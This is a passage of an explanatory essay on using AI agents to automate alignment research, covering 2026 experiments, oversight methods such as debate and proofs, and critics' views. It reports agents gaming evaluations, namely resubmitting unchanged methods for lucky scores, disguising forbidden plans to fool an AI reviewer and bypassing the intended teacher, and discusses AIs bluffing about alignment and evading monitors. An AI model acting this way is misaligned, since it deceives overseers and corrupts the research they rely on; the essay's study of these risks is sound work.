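The agents' best method also did well on math problems, scoring 0.94, but it scored only 0.47 on coding. Its near-perfect result was on small models. When Anthropic tried it on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tested only one method this way, so a different one might have worked.

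In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten known problems to fix, including deception, flattery and reward hacking (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the model, and the agents repeated the process for up to 48 hours. For all ten problems, the agents' top method also improved results on a test they had never seen.

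The agents beat the ideas of 28 experienced human researchers. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favors the agents, because their result was the best of about 150 attempts, while each person had up to eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it performed. The difference in cost may matter more, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150.

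Chen and colleagues also had one AI align a slightly stronger one, which is how the plan would have to work in an intelligence explosion. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. That version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

This result is impressive, but it is for an easy version of the problem. The two models were almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the unfinished one had already received some alignment training. The audit also covered only the ten problems that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether any model's improvements would survive a lot of further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

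### How could people check work they can't follow?

In these experiments, people had already decided what to measure and how to score it. Chen and colleagues chose problems with existing tests for this reason. They contrast these problems with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows. Christiano, Cotra and Mark Xu described that task in 2021.

The medical example has the same problem when there is no answer key. The model may have good evidence that its answer is wrong, but the judge can't see it. AIs have so far made the most progress on the parts of alignment research where people can measure results, but a superintelligence would be most dangerous where people can't measure them.

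Chen and colleagues cite a warning from Aleksandr Bowkis, Irving and others that automated researchers can be dangerous on such tasks because flawed human judgment lets their errors through. Anthropic raises a similar concern about its own agents. Its staff can still understand what the agents did and why, but later models might produce an "alien science" that people can't verify. The slowest part of alignment research could then shift from thinking of ideas to checking them.

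AIs could help with the checking. In a method called debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AIs argue against each other and a person decides which one is right. Someone who could not find the flaw in a thousand-page argument alone may recognize it once the opposing AI points it out. But the method fails if both AIs miss the flaw or cooperate to hide it, or if it is too complicated to explain to the judge.

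Mathematical proofs are another way to check some of the work. AIs might prove that a training method is safe under certain assumptions, and a computer can verify every step of such a proof even if no person could follow it. This could greatly reduce the need for human judgment, but people would still have to decide whether the assumptions are true of a real model and whether "safe" in the proof means what they want it to mean.

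### Would the AIs try their best?

Some of the automated researchers cheated. In the April experiment, the agents were supposed to improve how the student learned from its teacher. One found that the most common answer to each math problem was usually right, so it had the student choose that answer and ignore the teacher. Anthropic detected this and disqualified the result.

In August, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. In eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the AI reviewer would approve it. The researchers did not report any methods from the cheating attempts.

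That rate is low, but it includes only the cheating the monitor caught. Chen and colleagues write that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an AI more focused on reward might tamper with the scoring or choose misleading results.

An AI could also do bad alignment research without planning to take over. Poor work usually gets a low score when a benchmark measures the result, but a person who judges a paper by reading it can rate a persuasive mistake as highly as a real discovery. Training on those ratings could teach an AI to bluff about alignment, just as training taught the medical model to bluff about diseases. The danger would be greater if the AI also had goals of its own, because a false solution could leave it free to pursue them.

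An intelligence explosion would depend on very large teams of AIs, which may be harder to trust than single ones. Researchers writing on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did.

The plan therefore requires AIs that people can trust with alignment research before anyone has fully solved alignment. This isn't necessarily circular, because the first AI only has to be trustworthy enough to align a slightly better one, which can then align the next. But mistakes could build up. For illustration, if each step had a 95% chance of success, ten steps would have only about a 60% chance of all succeeding. People could raise those odds by finding and fixing failures between steps, and a pause would give them more time to do it.

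### The companies' case and their critics

Anthropic's main argument is that safety research has to keep pace as AI begins to build itself, and its *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) presents automation as a way to do that. If AIs make capabilities research several times as fast while people do alignment research at the old pace, alignment will fall further behind every month.

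Anthropic also argues that AIs that can cheaply test a very large number of ideas don't need a great researcher's instinct for promising ones. Better ways for weak models to teach strong ones could then help train AIs to judge research that has no simple score. But the company acknowledges that its April results don't mean its models are general-purpose alignment scientists, and that it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation.

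Chen and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with Anthropic, explain why automating alignment research may not be enough for it to keep up with capabilities. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour to train. More serious failures might appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days, so experiments on them would take much longer. Researchers can usually find out sooner whether a model has become more capable, so capabilities could improve faster than alignment even if AIs worked equally hard on both.

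Lifland calls the companies' plans for using AI to speed up safety research "nebulous", and he thinks alignment will take more than a year or two even with that help. Bensinger and colleagues, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding.

Some of the disagreement is about whether people can solve the problem at all. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records an August debate between Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of Bensinger's co-authors. Yudkowsky said that current human institutions, or anything close to them, could not align superintelligence. Irving, now chief scientist at the research organization Resolution, indicated that he strongly disagreed.

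In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic posting as evhub (2025), wrote that most language models at the time were "pretty well aligned". He thought it would be a close call whether to trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus or those of an average person, but he was still very worried about later models.

The experiments of 2026 support the companies' position on problems that people can already describe and measure. Automated researchers are cheap and fast, and their ideas often do better than the human ideas they were compared with. The critics have the stronger case on superintelligence, because nobody has shown that AIs can solve alignment problems for which people have no reliable test.

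A public schedule would make the plan easier to judge. Anthropic's public safety roadmap is meant to set out some of its highest-priority goals, but Cheng pointed out in November that it contained no goal for alignment.
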